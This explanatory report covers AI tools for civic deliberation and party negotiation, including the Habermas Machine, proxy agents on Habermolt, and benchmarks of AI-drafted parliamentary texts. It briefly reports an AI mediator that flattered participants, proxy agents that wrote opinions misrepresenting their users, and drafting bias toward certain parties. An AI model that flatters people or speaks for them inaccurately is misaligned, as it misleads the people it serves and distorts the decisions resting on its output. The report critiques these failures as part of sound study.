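Officials could try to widen the range of options by having several AI agents debate the charge. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a 2026 study presented at the machine learning conference ICML, compared such debates with human ones. It covers 1,980 runs with five agents each, on 12 topics that citizens' assemblies had discussed. A third of the runs were controls in which the agents answered a survey twice without talking. On a scale of 0 to 4 for qualities such as respect and giving reasons, the AI discussions scored 2.94 and the human ones 2.98, a difference that could be due to chance.

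The AI groups had a much narrower range of views than the human groups. The study measures diversity as the average distance between two participants' survey answers, which was 6.5 for the AI groups and 18.8 for the humans. People's views also moved closer together during discussion, while the agents' views moved slightly apart.

*The Deliberative Deficit* (Flechtner, 2026) examines whether discussion in the same experiment made participants' reasoning more consistent. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of the arguments and the correlation between their rankings of the policies, then take the gap between the two. The consistency score is 1 minus twice the average gap. If two councillors' ratings correlate at 0.6 and their rankings at 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the score is 0.8. They can score highly while disagreeing about the policies,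 as long as they disagree about the arguments to a similar degree.

Discussion raised the human score by about 0.099 but the AI score by only 0.029, even when the agents had explicit instructions on how to deliberate. The agents did best on a practical question about a bridge in Fremantle, Australia. Discussion made their scores worse on Swiss healthcare reform and on begging in Uppsala, Sweden, where the disputes were largely about values. If that pattern holds, simulated debate would help the council more in deciding where to put the cameras than in deciding who should pay.

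Some of the narrowness comes from the set-up. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions and random variation switched off. Mixing models from different developers raised diversity only to about 9.5. When Flechtner gave each agent a set of values drawn from the answers of real assembly members, diversity rose to 27.7, well above the human figure. The agents' reasoning did not become more consistent, but that matters less for a city that only wants a wide range of ideas at this stage. For that purpose, instructions based on real residents' views seem to work better than adding a second model.

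The city should not treat the simulated residents' opinions as a poll. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that agents can produce varied and well-reasoned arguments even when their opinions do not reliably represent the population. An agent playing a night-shift carer might suggest a useful exemption, but the council would still need to ask real carers whether they would accept it.

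### A procedure for the congestion charge

The council could organise the work in six steps:

1. The councillors debate and publish their aims, limits, baseline and criteria before anyone runs a model. For example, they might want 15 percent less peak traffic than the forecast for 2030, with costs covered within three years. If the parties can't agree on criteria, officials rank the options under both sets.
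2. Three teams draft options separately. One works without AI, and the other two use models from different developers. These two teams also give their models different briefs taken from the consultation, such as the shopkeeper who could live with £5 if the buses ran later.
3. Officials merge duplicates and check the rest against the law and the budget. A city lawyer confirms each legal objection and states whether the law forbids the option or only makes it risky.
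4. Analysts run every remaining option through the same traffic model and report a range instead of a single number.
5. Each option names the people who would lose from it and estimates how much.
6. Discarded options stay in the published paper, with the reason and the name of the person who dropped them. Any five councillors can bring one back.

Part of the resulting paper might look like this:

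| Option | Main losers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| £5 at peak hours, 60% of revenue to suburban buses | Suburban drivers, until the new buses run | Kept |
| £10 all day, all revenue to streets in the centre | Suburban drivers, night-shift carers | Kept, although the Alliance opposes it |
| More bus lanes, no charge | Drivers who lose a lane, taxpayers | Kept |
| A tax on workplace parking | Firms with car parks, and their staff | Dropped: the lawyer doubts that the council has the power |

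The fourth option might come back if the national government gave the city that power. The second stays on the list because a party can change what it will accept, and because rejecting the option should be up to the councillors.

Officials can also compare the separate teams' lists to get a rough estimate of how many options the teams have missed. Suppose one team finds 12 options, another finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's options. If it also found half of all the options, there are about 20, and the two teams have found 16 of them. This estimate assumes that the teams think independently. Two teams using similar models will tend to produce the same ideas and miss the same ones, which makes their lists look more complete than they are. One of the two teams compared should therefore be the one that worked without AI.

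## Finding a statement that divided citizens can accept

The council in the invented city has finished its options paper but still doesn't know what residents on opposite sides could accept. It could gather some of them and ask a skilled mediator to look for wording that suits everyone. An AI mediator is software that does this job by reading several people's positions and proposing text they might all accept.

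The best-tested example is Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine. It is named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained and tested it with 5,734 UK residents.

### Drafts, predicted votes and real votes

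A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never talk to each other. Each person has five minutes to write an opinion in private, and the average opinion is 65 words long. A language model then drafts 16 group statements from these opinions. A second, smaller model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts. An aggregation rule then combines the predicted rankings into one group choice, before anyone has seen a statement.

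It repeats this procedure to produce several statements, and the participants rank them. The same rule picks the winner from their real rankings. Each person then writes a private critique of the winning statement. The machine uses the critiques to draft revised statements, which the group ranks. In a final vote, participants choose between the original winner and the revised winner. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

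The researchers trained the smaller model on earlier participants' rankings to predict new ones. They split each ranking into pairs (for example, this person preferred draft 3 to draft 7) and fitted a Bradley-Terry model, which gives each draft a score for each person. If drafts 3 and 7 have scores r₃ and r₇, the predicted probability that the person prefers draft 3 is 1 / (1 + e^−(r₃ − r₇)). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead for draft 3 gives 73 percent.

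In their 2026 paper on AI mediation, Tessler and colleagues say that this simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups endorsed. A council that only pastes residents' opinions into a chatbot and asks for common ground therefore leaves out the most useful part.

### The rule that picks the winner

Suppose five residents of the invented city are considering three statements:

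- A: The city should charge £10 all day.
- B: The city should charge £5 at peak hours, once the evening buses run later.
- C: The city should build bus lanes and charge nobody.

Three residents from the centre rank A over B over C. Two from the suburbs rank C over B over A. The winner depends on how the city counts:

| Aggregation rule | What it looks at | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Majority comparison | How many people prefer one statement to another | A |
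| Protecting the worst-off person | The lowest place anyone gives a statement | B |
| Adding up scores | How much people like each statement | Depends on the scores |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time by majority preference. In a group of five, for example, if statement A beats both B and C by three votes to two, A wins even if two of the five people like it least.

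Majority preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose four of nine voters rank A over B over C, three rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. Then A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. The Schulze method resolves this by comparing chains of victories, rating each chain by the winner's votes in its narrowest victory. A's chain to C through B has a strength of 6, while C's direct victory over A has a strength of 5. A's direct victory over B also has a strength of 6, while B's chain to A through C has a strength of 5. A is stronger in both comparisons and wins, so the method overrides the narrowest of the three majorities, which preferred C to A.

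The method also prevents near-copies of a statement from splitting its vote, which matters when a machine writes the candidates. If the software produced three almost identical versions of A and each of the five residents voted only for a favourite, A's three supporters might each choose a different version, and C would win with two votes.

A rule that protects the worst-off person would choose B, because nobody puts it last. DeepMind's researchers tried both rules of this kind and rules that add up everyone's satisfaction on a predecessor of the Habermas Machine. Adding up satisfaction takes account of how much people care, but it also rewards exaggeration. Suppose the three central residents honestly score A at 10, B at 6 and C at 0, and the two suburban residents score C at 10, B at 7 and A at 0. B wins with 32 points to A's 30 and C's 20. If one supporter of A now falsely scores B at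 0, B falls to 26 and A wins.

No technical test can determine which rule is right. Majority comparison can leave two-fifths of a group with nothing. Protecting the worst-off person works well among five neighbours, but among a thousand residents it could let the one who is hardest to please decide for everyone else. Like the criteria for ranking policy options, the rule is a political choice that the councillors should make in public beforehand. If statement A wins under one rule and statement B under another, the councillors can learn more about the city from that difference than from either statement alone.

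### What the experiment found

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators had training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred, but they weren't professionals. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements averaged 126 words, against 105 for the mediators', but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. The 155 outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but their ratings showed no detectable difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The comparison covers only first drafts, because the human mediators had no chance to revise after critiques.

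Revision seems to help. In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 percent of the time. To check whether they simply liked whatever came after more effort, the researchers ran another test in which everyone wrote critiques but the machine received only some of them. Groups gave higher rankings to the statements that used the critiques.

The discussions also left groups less divided. The researchers measured agreement by subtracting the minority's percentage from the majority's, so a group split four to one scores 60 and a group split three to two scores 20. The average score rose by about eight points, a modest change roughly equivalent to one person joining the majority in one of every five discussions. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. Groups whose members only read each other's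 opinions, without a mediator, did not move closer together.

It is less clear that the AI itself caused the convergence. Opinions converged to a similar degree in rounds where the human mediator's statement won. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the effect may come from having a mediator, human or machine, who hears everyone privately and writes a statement they can accept.

The revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional weight, but people's own views moved more often towards the majority. The researchers converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then estimated how heavily each statement drew on the minority's opinions. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their size, and 0.36 after the critiques. The majority grew in 29 to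 32 percent of rounds and the minority in 20 to 26 percent. The weight also doesn't measure whether the minority got anything it wanted. A sentence expressing regret about the burden on suburban drivers would add to their weight even if they still had to pay £10.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. It met for an hour a week over three weeks in April and May 2023 and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose again. Support for reducing the number of people in prison went from 60 to 75 percent, and support for an easier asylum policy went from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements had caused the shifts. But the assembly left out the expert testimony and fact-finding that take up much of a real assembly's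 time, so its three hours can't be fairly compared with the several weekends that real assemblies usually take.

The machine writes a statement in seconds, while the human mediators needed several minutes. The difference hardly matters for one group of five, because the participants still spend a quarter of an hour on each question. It matters more when there are many groups. If the 4,000 people who replied to the city's consultation met in groups of five, a mediator who took five minutes per statement would need almost 67 hours to write one for every group.

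### What nobody has tested

The statements in these experiments were not binding. Participants earned a fee whatever the group concluded, and none stood to pay a new charge or lose a seat on the council. No drivers' association, trade union or party took part. The researchers also screened out questions likely to provoke offensive comments. The machine doesn't check facts, so if three residents believe a false rumour that the charge applies to ambulances, the group statement may repeat it.

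Real stakes would give people a reason to misstate their views. A drivers' association could coach its members to write more extreme opinions than they hold, in the hope of pulling the statement towards their side. Tessler and colleagues accept that the machine relies on people giving their sincere opinions, that repeat users might learn to manipulate it, and that the effects would be hard to predict. They consider it an open question whether participants would act in good faith when the outcome mattered.

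No outside team appears to have repeated the full experiment either. Studies from 2025 and 2026 test related tasks, with mixed results. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) is the most encouraging for AI mediation. It compared disputes between two people with an AI mediator, a human mediator and no mediator. Negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on the study's scale after the AI's messages, but did not fall significantly with a human mediator or with none. The AI also helped both sides gain more in disputes where both could gain. *Generating Place-Based Compromises Between Two Points of View* (2026) found that people strongly preferred AI-written compromises that showed similar empathy for both viewpoints.

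*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) reports a less welcome result from a comparison of AI and human mediators, who spoke to each party before a negotiation. The AI's messages affirmed what people said about twice as often as the human mediators' did (36.6 against 18.9 percent), and users complained that it was too positive. After talking to the AI, people rated the disputed issues as slightly more important, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. A mediator that keeps telling a suburban driver how reasonable she is may make her harder to satisfy. The researchers rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more. Both this study and the one on emotion concern negotiation, which is more like bargaining between political parties than a discussion among citizens.

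Another doubt is whether the Habermas Machine's favourable result for minorities, found in groups of up to five, would hold in large groups. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time on two questions, tariffs and how AI changes people's lives. Every model was worse at representing people who considered their own view a minority one than at representing everyone else.

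### Fishkin's trilemma

The political scientist James Fishkin argues that democracies face a trilemma, because three goals of public discussion are hard to achieve together. The goals are political equality, so that everyone's voice counts the same; inclusion, so that as many people as possible take part; and deliberation, so that people think carefully about the question. A referendum offers equality and inclusion, but voters may give the question little thought. An online forum lets everyone in and allows argument, but the loudest and best organised participants dominate. A citizens' assembly offers careful discussion among equals, but leaves out nearly the whole population.

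In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues set out how AI might ease each part of it. For equality, they rely on the aggregation rule, which is open to inspection and gives every ranking the same weight. Equal weight means little if the model predicts some people's rankings badly, and language models may do worse with people who write in non-standard English, which would make their proxy votes less accurate. The researchers suggest showing people their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

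An AI assistant could support deliberation by explaining the subject to participants beforehand and helping them put their views into words. But an assistant that builds rapport with people can also steer them.

The proposal for inclusion is to work in layers. A thousand residents would sit at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters. Residents could read the statements at every level and see where their point was dropped. This is probably better than feeding 1,000 opinions into one model, which might produce a statement that everyone endorses but that is too bland to use.

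Layers can let a minority decide the outcome, though, as electoral districts can. If each level followed its majority, six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters, or 216 of the 1,000 residents, could prevail. Such an extreme result is unlikely if the city assigns seats at random, but much more likely if neighbours sit together. The city should therefore mix the tables and put the final statement to all 1,000 residents. Nobody has yet tested the layered version in a real decision, and it would include only people willing to join a discussion led by AI.

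### Whether agreement is the right goal

Several political theorists object to the machine's purpose more than its performance. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, thinks AI can benefit deliberation but worries about what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whose moral views it includes, and how it affects people's capacity to decide for themselves. Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, summarises the central argument, which is that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition of the kind of discourse that should guide deliberation, not as the goal of discussion. On one reading, people must be able to suppose that agreement is possible, or there would be no point in giving each other reasons. A discussion that ends in clear disagreement hasn't necessarily failed.

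*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) adds that the machine's design narrows what counts as politics and gives people a secondary role. *Democracy Needs Friction To Function*, an essay in Noema, objects that the designers treated convergence as proof of success, and so assumed from the start that consensus is democracy's goal. This isn't quite fair, because the researchers trained the machine to write statements that people endorse and measured the convergence of opinions afterwards. But training a machine to maximise endorsement still favours statements that leave out whatever people would argue about.

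Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground can consist of propositions that people accept for the sake of the conversation, even if they don't all believe them. One such proposition might be that the group agrees on one thing and disagrees on another. People may also endorse a text because they consider the process fair. The statements are proposals that participants can criticise or reject, not binding policy. Revel and Pénigaud (2025) take a similar position in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, comparing the output of such systems to a compass, which helps a group find its way without fixing the route. In their view, the output can help people discover what they share, but it becomes dangerous if governments treat it as a decision.

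The reply is convincing about how a council should use the machine, but less convincing about how the machine selects a statement. One statement about the congestion charge might be that everyone wants a city that is easy to get around. Another might be that everyone wants less traffic and later buses, but that residents disagree about whether drivers should pay before the buses run. The second is far more useful to the council, but the first might win the vote.

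Zaghouani proposes changing what the machine maximises. Besides endorsement, a statement would earn points for covering each cluster of opinion and reflecting minority views, and lose points for leaving out strong objections. Suppose the bland statement scores 0.9 for endorsement and 0.8 for omitted objections, and the specific one scores 0.7 and 0.1. The bland one wins on endorsement alone, but if omissions count half as much as endorsement, the specific one wins by 0.65 (0.7 − 0.05) to 0.5 (0.9 − 0.4). Choosing the weights is as political as choosing the voting rule, and Zaghouani would have facilitators and participants' representatives agree limits on them beforehand. His design also requires each statement to name the conflicts that remain, lets people challenge any clause that misrepresents them, and leaves final approval to people. To check whether a person's contribution influenced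 a clause, the software would remove the contribution and generate the clause again. The proposal has no results yet.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) distinguishes AI that finds agreement among positions people wrote themselves from AI that writes the agreed position for them. It favours the first, which is close to what the voting tool Polis does. That approach would address much of Volpe's worry but, like Polis, it can't find a statement that no resident has written. A reasonable compromise is to let the AI draft such a statement, label it as machine-written, and include people's own statements in the same vote.

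### Sending an AI representative

The Habermas Machine saves the mediator's time, but each participant still needs 15 minutes per question. If the city asked residents about 40 questions a year, answering them all would take each person ten hours, and most would drop out long before the end. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website meant to remove this limit by having AI agents deliberate on people's behalf.

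Each user's agent first interviews the user and keeps notes on their views. It looks through the open discussions at intervals the user chooses and joins those where it judges its notes sufficient. It writes an opinion in the user's name, ranks the candidate statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. Discussions have no fixed rounds, so the site places each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look at it. Users can also ask for an interview on a particular topic before their agent takes part. They can edit their agent's notes, opinions and rankings at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. A weekly email shows them the recent action that another AI model rates most likely to have misrepresented them.

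By May 2026 the site's 159 agents had produced 2,404 opinions in 140 discussions. Low and colleagues tested indirectly whether the agents represented their users faithfully by checking how varied the opinions were, since real people with different views should not all sound alike. On a scale where 1 means that two texts are as similar as possible, opinions that agents wrote from their notes scored 0.745 on average, and opinions written after an interview on the topic scored 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from such interviews, so the comparison is rough. In the worst discussion, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Neither longer notes nor a wider range of agents from outside the site made opinions more distinctive.

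The likely explanation is that when an agent's notes contain little about a subject, the language model fills the gap with a generic answer. Suppose a suburban driver tells her agent that she hates traffic and worries about air pollution. Months later the agent joins a discussion on the congestion charge and supports £10 a day. It is reasonable to infer support from either concern, but she has no bus to take instead and would have opposed the charge. If a thousand agents make the same inference, the council sees a consensus that the people they represent don't share. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) found a related tendency in a less political setting.

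Users seldom catch such mistakes. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents, only 8 had ever revised one. It seems more likely that most of the others never looked than that they were satisfied. When a user does make a correction, the agent applies it only to future discussions, so the user has to fix its earlier opinions by hand.

Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a final statement, and found a tension between representing the participants and being specific enough to act on. The site's own method did best on representation, but two AI judges gave its statements only 2.2 and 1.5 out of 5 for being actionable. Simply asking a model to "be specific" produced the most actionable statements, at 3.9 and 2.9. It is unclear how well those statements represented people. One judge preferred them to a plain AI summary in 26 percent of clear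 verdicts and the other in 87 percent, so the city would have to ask the users themselves.

Even with better notes, Habermolt would have another drawback. People deliberate partly because a good argument sometimes changes their minds, but on Habermolt the user is absent when the arguments take place. The driver might have accepted £5 after reading what a night-shift carer wrote. Her agent can guess at that, but its guess doesn't make her any more willing to accept the charge when it comes. For a question that affects her this much, the agent would do better to tell her that the discussion is open, show her the strongest argument on each side, and wait for her to approve an opinion before it counts. That might take her five minutes, which is still only a third of the time the Habermas Machine requires.

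## Brokering a deal between political parties

Residents of the invented city may agree on less traffic and later bus service, but neither the Civic Party nor the Suburban Alliance can pass anything without the other. An AI mediator could help the two parties look for a deal. However, party negotiators choose what to say for different reasons than the volunteers who tested the Habermas Machine did.

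### What negotiators bring to the table

A party negotiator has less freedom than a resident in a discussion group, who speaks for herself and can change her mind on the spot. The negotiator has a mandate, the party's instructions on what to seek and how far to go, and the party can reject a text even if every negotiator accepts it. In the Dutch coalition talks of January 2026, negotiators finished discussing the content on 28 January and sent the draft to the parliamentary groups of D66, VVD and CDA the same day. The groups proposed changes, and their chairs agreed the next day how to work them into the text, according to the official report in Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publication service.

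Negotiators also have leverage, which depends on what happens to each side if the talks collapse. If the Alliance expects to win the spring election, it loses little by waiting and can demand more. Each party also keeps its limit secret. The Alliance would accept a charge of £6, but if the Civic Party knew that, it would have no reason to offer £4.

Finally, parties have to trust each other's promises, because the two halves of a deal seldom take effect together. A charge can start in spring, while new buses may take another year. Coalition partners address this partly by writing down dates. In July 2026 Germany's governing parties agreed a package on pensions and tax (Bundesregierung, 2026). They promised a set of laws by the end of 2026, based on a commission's recommendations, and income tax relief from 1 January 2027. The package also refers back to the original coalition agreement. The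 invented council could go further by starting the charge only once the buses are running.

### A trade over the charge and the buses

Suppose the council is considering a £5 charge and a separate plan to pay for suburban buses from the general budget. The table shows how much each party values each outcome compared with changing nothing, which is worth 0.

| Outcome | Civic Party | Suburban Alliance |
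|---|---|---|
| Charge alone | +6 | −2 |
| Suburban buses alone | −2 | +6 |
| Both | +4 | +4 |

The Alliance blocks the charge and the Civic Party blocks the buses. If the parties put both measures into one vote, each gains 4 points. Political scientists call this logrolling. It works here because each party cares more about its own measure than about stopping the other one. If the Alliance lost 7 points from the charge instead of 2, the package would leave it 1 point worse off, and it would refuse.

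A trade between two measures is easy to spot, but 20 measures that the council can accept or reject make 1,048,576 possible packages. A computer can check them all quickly if it knows what each package is worth to each party. The value of one measure may also depend on which others pass. The buses, for example, are worth more to the Alliance if the charge gives its voters a reason to use them.

A trade that helps both parties can still be bad for the city. Suppose each of the two measures takes 5 points from people whom neither party represents. The parties gain 8 points between them, but those people lose 10. The mediator won't count those losses unless somebody enters them, so the list of losers in the options paper should go to the negotiators too.

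### When a party overstates its loss

Now suppose the AI mediator tries to be fair by giving both parties the same gain. It can shift parking revenue between streets in the centre and streets in the suburbs, and one party loses a point for every point the other gains. If both parties report their values honestly, each gains 4 from the package and the mediator shifts no revenue.

The Civic Party then claims that the buses would cost it 5 points instead of 2. Its reported gain falls to 1 (6 − 5), while the Alliance still reports 4. To equalise the reported gains, the mediator moves 1.5 points of parking revenue to the centre, which brings both to 2.5. The Civic Party's true gain is now 5.5. The Alliance accepts because 2.5 is better than nothing.

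| What the parties report | Civic Party's true gain | Alliance's true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Both tell the truth | 4 | 4 |
| Civic Party claims a loss of 5 | 5.5 | 2.5 |
| Both claim a loss of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Both claim a loss of 8 | 0 (no deal) | 0 (no deal) |

Under this rule, each point of exaggeration gains a party half a point, as long as the reports still leave room for a deal. If both parties claim a loss of 8, each reports a net loss of 2, and the mediator finds no zone of agreement even though each party would have gained 4 from a deal. Human mediators face the same problem, but an experienced one may know from past talks that the Civic Party always complains about buses. An AI mediator that has only the parties' submissions treats the claimed loss as accurate.

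The city's finance office can check some claims, such as what the buses would cost, but not others, such as how angry the Civic Party's voters would be. The mediator could also stop asking for numbers and instead offer the plain package, ask each party privately for a yes or no, and announce the result only if both accept. A party that stands to gain 4 would then give up that gain by refusing. This works only if both parties believe the offer is final, because the Civic Party will say no if it expects a better one next week.

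*Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) describes a mediator that asks questions in rounds instead of collecting every private value at the start. The mediator stops when it finds a deal that cannot be improved for one side without hurting the other. The parties reveal less this way, but they can still give false answers. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026) studies language models as trusted holders of private information. Confidentiality should make the Alliance less afraid that the Civic Party will learn its £6 limit, but it does not reduce what a party can gain by misleading the mediator.

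Whether a mediator is worth having may depend on how much the parties disclose. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) compared two ways for AI agents to trade in 30 simulated markets. The agents either bargained directly for up to eight turns or had a mediator propose a trade that both had to accept. With complete information, the mediator came close to the largest possible total gain. With little or only rough information, the agents did better by bargaining directly, because they could learn from each other's offers. The mediated and direct versions also differed in their instructions and goals, and trading two resources is much simpler than forming a government. Still, party negotiators usually have limited information, as in the markets where the mediator did worse.

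### Proposing a text that beats the status quo

*AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (Briman, Shapiro and Talmon, 2025) describes a procedure for building a majority around a text. Each participant has an ideal text and, in the simplest version, accepts any proposal that is closer to it than the status quo is. Everyone starts as a group of one. A mediator picks two groups and proposes a text between their positions, nearer to that of the larger group. Those who accept it form a new group, and the rest stay in their existing groups. The mediator repeats this until one group contains a majority.

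Suppose a neighbouring city has no charge and a council of 30 with three parties. The first has 6 seats and wants an £8 charge, the second has 12 and wants £5, and the third, a drivers' party, has 12 and wants no charge. The mediator averages the first two positions, weighted by seats: (6 × 8 + 12 × 5) / 18 = £6. This is £2 from the first party's ideal and £1 from the second's, while the status quo is £8 and £5 away, so both accept. Together they hold 18 of the 30 seats, so the procedure stops without any concession to the drivers' party.

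A party can gain by exaggerating here as well. If the smallest party claims to want £11, the weighted average rises to £7, closer to the £8 it really wants, and the middle party still prefers £7 to no charge. Briman and colleagues assume that the mediator knows everyone's true ideal, and leave misreporting to future work.

To apply the procedure to text, software converts each sentence into 512 numbers that represent its meaning, so that similar sentences lie close together. A language model writes ten sentences that combine the positions of two groups, and the program proposes the one closest to the weighted average of those positions. Briman and colleagues tested this with 10 to 1,000 simulated participants who had to agree on a sentence of at most 15 words about global warming. A majority formed after an average of 4.8 proposals, compared with 7.5 when the model wrote only one sentence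 at a time and 41.8 when it proposed random sentences. Writing several drafts and selecting one therefore seems to help, as it did in the Habermas Machine.

No people took part, and a language model wrote the simulated participants' ideal sentences. Similar wording is also a poor guide to what a party will accept. "The charge starts before the buses" and "The charge starts after the buses" differ by one word, but the Alliance might vote for one and against the other. Briman and colleagues acknowledge that distance between texts may not reflect preferences in every field.

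The results on group discipline are more relevant to parliaments. In some simulations, members could leave a group for a new one only if enough of the old group approved the proposal. When members also followed their own interests strictly, some runs had not produced a majority after 10,000 proposals. Every other combination of conditions produced a majority, including those in which members sometimes accepted a text worse for them than the status quo. Real parties occasionally accept such texts, but a mediator shouldn't rely on them to do so.

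### Drafting for the European Parliament

The largest test of AI drafting between parties is *PoliCon* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 2,225 records of European Parliament decisions from 2009 to 2022, with the debates, final texts and votes. The researchers gave language models a summary of the issue and of each party's position, and asked for a resolution that would meet a stated goal. They varied the number of parties, the voting rule and the goal to produce 28,620 scenarios. They assigned seats at random, so a party that is small in reality could hold half the chamber.

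Some scenarios required a simple majority and others two-thirds. In a third kind, the draft needed a majority overall and at least 60 percent support within one party that held a veto. Two further goals, protecting the least satisfied party and maximising total satisfaction, did not depend on seats.

A second AI model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each party's support from 0 to 9. In one example about falling dairy prices, four parties hold 50, 20, 20 and 10 percent of the seats, and 50, 90, 70 and 30 percent of their members support the draft. Weighted by seats, overall support is 25 + 18 + 14 + 3 = 60 percent, enough for a simple majority but not for two-thirds.

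These are the results with four parties. The first three columns of figures show the share of drafts that passed, and the last two show satisfaction on the scale from 0 to 9.

| Drafter | Simple majority | Two-thirds | One party has a veto | Least satisfied party | Average party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest party's position, unchanged | 74% | 37% | 44% | 2.02 | 4.79 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80% | 39% | 55% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
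| Llama-3.3-70B | 78% | 45% | 55% | 3.42 | 6.40 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 82% | 47% | 57% | 3.46 | 6.39 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 57% | 62% | 3.80 | 6.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89% | 57% | 64% | 3.78 | 6.62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 57% | 66% | 3.91 | 6.56 |

The models were good at finding a simple majority but much worse when they needed broader support. With two parties, as in the invented city, drafts from three of the six models won a simple majority less often than the larger party's unchanged position did. Zhang and colleagues chose the parties that had voted most differently on each issue, which probably made the two-party scenarios especially hard. Success also varied by subject. With four parties and a two-thirds rule, 72 percent of GPT-4o's drafts on the EU's internal market passed, compared with 49 percent on foreign and security policy.

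Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on the largest party instead of uniting smaller ones. They compared how much the largest party contributed to a draft's support relative to the other parties. The ratio was 0.91 to 0.95 for drafts that passed and 0.58 to 0.67 for drafts that failed. Part of this gap would appear whoever wrote the drafts, because a draft that loses a party with half the seats will usually fail. To show that the AI's strategy is unusual, the study would have to compare it with human drafters working on the same scenarios.

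There is better evidence for a separate bias towards certain parties. Even with random seats, the models' drafts tended to satisfy the parties that had supported the real resolutions. Texts chosen at random from the parties' positions did not show this pattern. This may be because the models have learned the language of the larger parties better. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) measured how well small open models predicted speeches in the European Parliament, and speeches by the two largest groups were among the most predictable. Nobody has shown that this causes the bias in drafting. The invented council could check the mediator with the same name-swapping test that officials could use on the options paper, and remove the party names if swapping them changes the draft.

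All the PoliCon scores depend on the AI judge. Its scores correlated at 0.83 with how parties actually voted, where 1 is a perfect match. On 100 AI-written drafts, it differed from 20 human raters by an average of 1.61 points on the ten-level scale. For a party with half the seats, an error of that size moves the total by 0.8 points, which can change whether a draft passes. Half of the raters had a background in AI and the others were law students, so none of them had to defend a vote to a party.

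The correlation may also overstate how well the judge performs, because another model, DeepSeek-R1, had the vote results when it summarised the parties' positions from the debates. Its summaries could therefore contain hints of how each party voted, which nobody would have during a live negotiation.

A deeper problem is that the judge's instructions reserve the top scores for drafts that deliver everything a party wants "without any dilution or compromise". The judge rates how well the draft fits the party's position and whether it is feasible, but not whether the party would prefer it to no deal. In the trade over the charge and the buses, both parties would vote for the package, yet this judge would mark it down for each of them. PoliCon may therefore understate how often AI drafts could pass in a real parliament, especially under the two-thirds rule.

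The six models date from 2024 and 2025, and no one appears to have published PoliCon scores for newer ones. Current models are much more capable, so the pass rates in the table are probably out of date. *Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses UN Security Council records from 1994 to 2024 to test how well models predict votes, judge which countries would draft a resolution together, and write statements. It does not test bargaining.

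### Replaying the Flemish coalition talks

PoliCon involves no negotiation, since the model receives every position at once and writes a single text. *Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the bargaining and compared the outcome with a real agreement. After the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, the nationalist N-VA governed with the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld.

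Chatbots tend to be agreeable and neutral, so they imitate politicians poorly. Van Mulders and colleagues therefore trained a separate version of Google's Gemma 3 model on each party's manifesto, rewarding answers that defended the party and discouraging neutral ones. Each of these party agents could also look up passages in its own manifesto. Another agent played the formateur, the politician who leads coalition talks, and revised a draft agreement over four rounds. The researchers ran the talks three times on 22 policy areas, which produced 2,629 provisions. A different AI model traced each provision to the manifestos and checked whether it appeared in the agreement that the real parties signed.

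| Provisions | In the real agreement | Partly in it | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 9.9% | 35.9% | 54.2% |
| Kept intact from one manifesto | 13.9% | 38.9% | 47.2% |
| Combined from competing proposals | 14.2% | 44.7% | 41.1% |
| No valid source in a manifesto | 4.3% | 24.1% | 71.6% |
| Education | 23.2% | 51.8% | 25.0% |
| Finance and budget | 1.1% | 27.2% | 71.7% |

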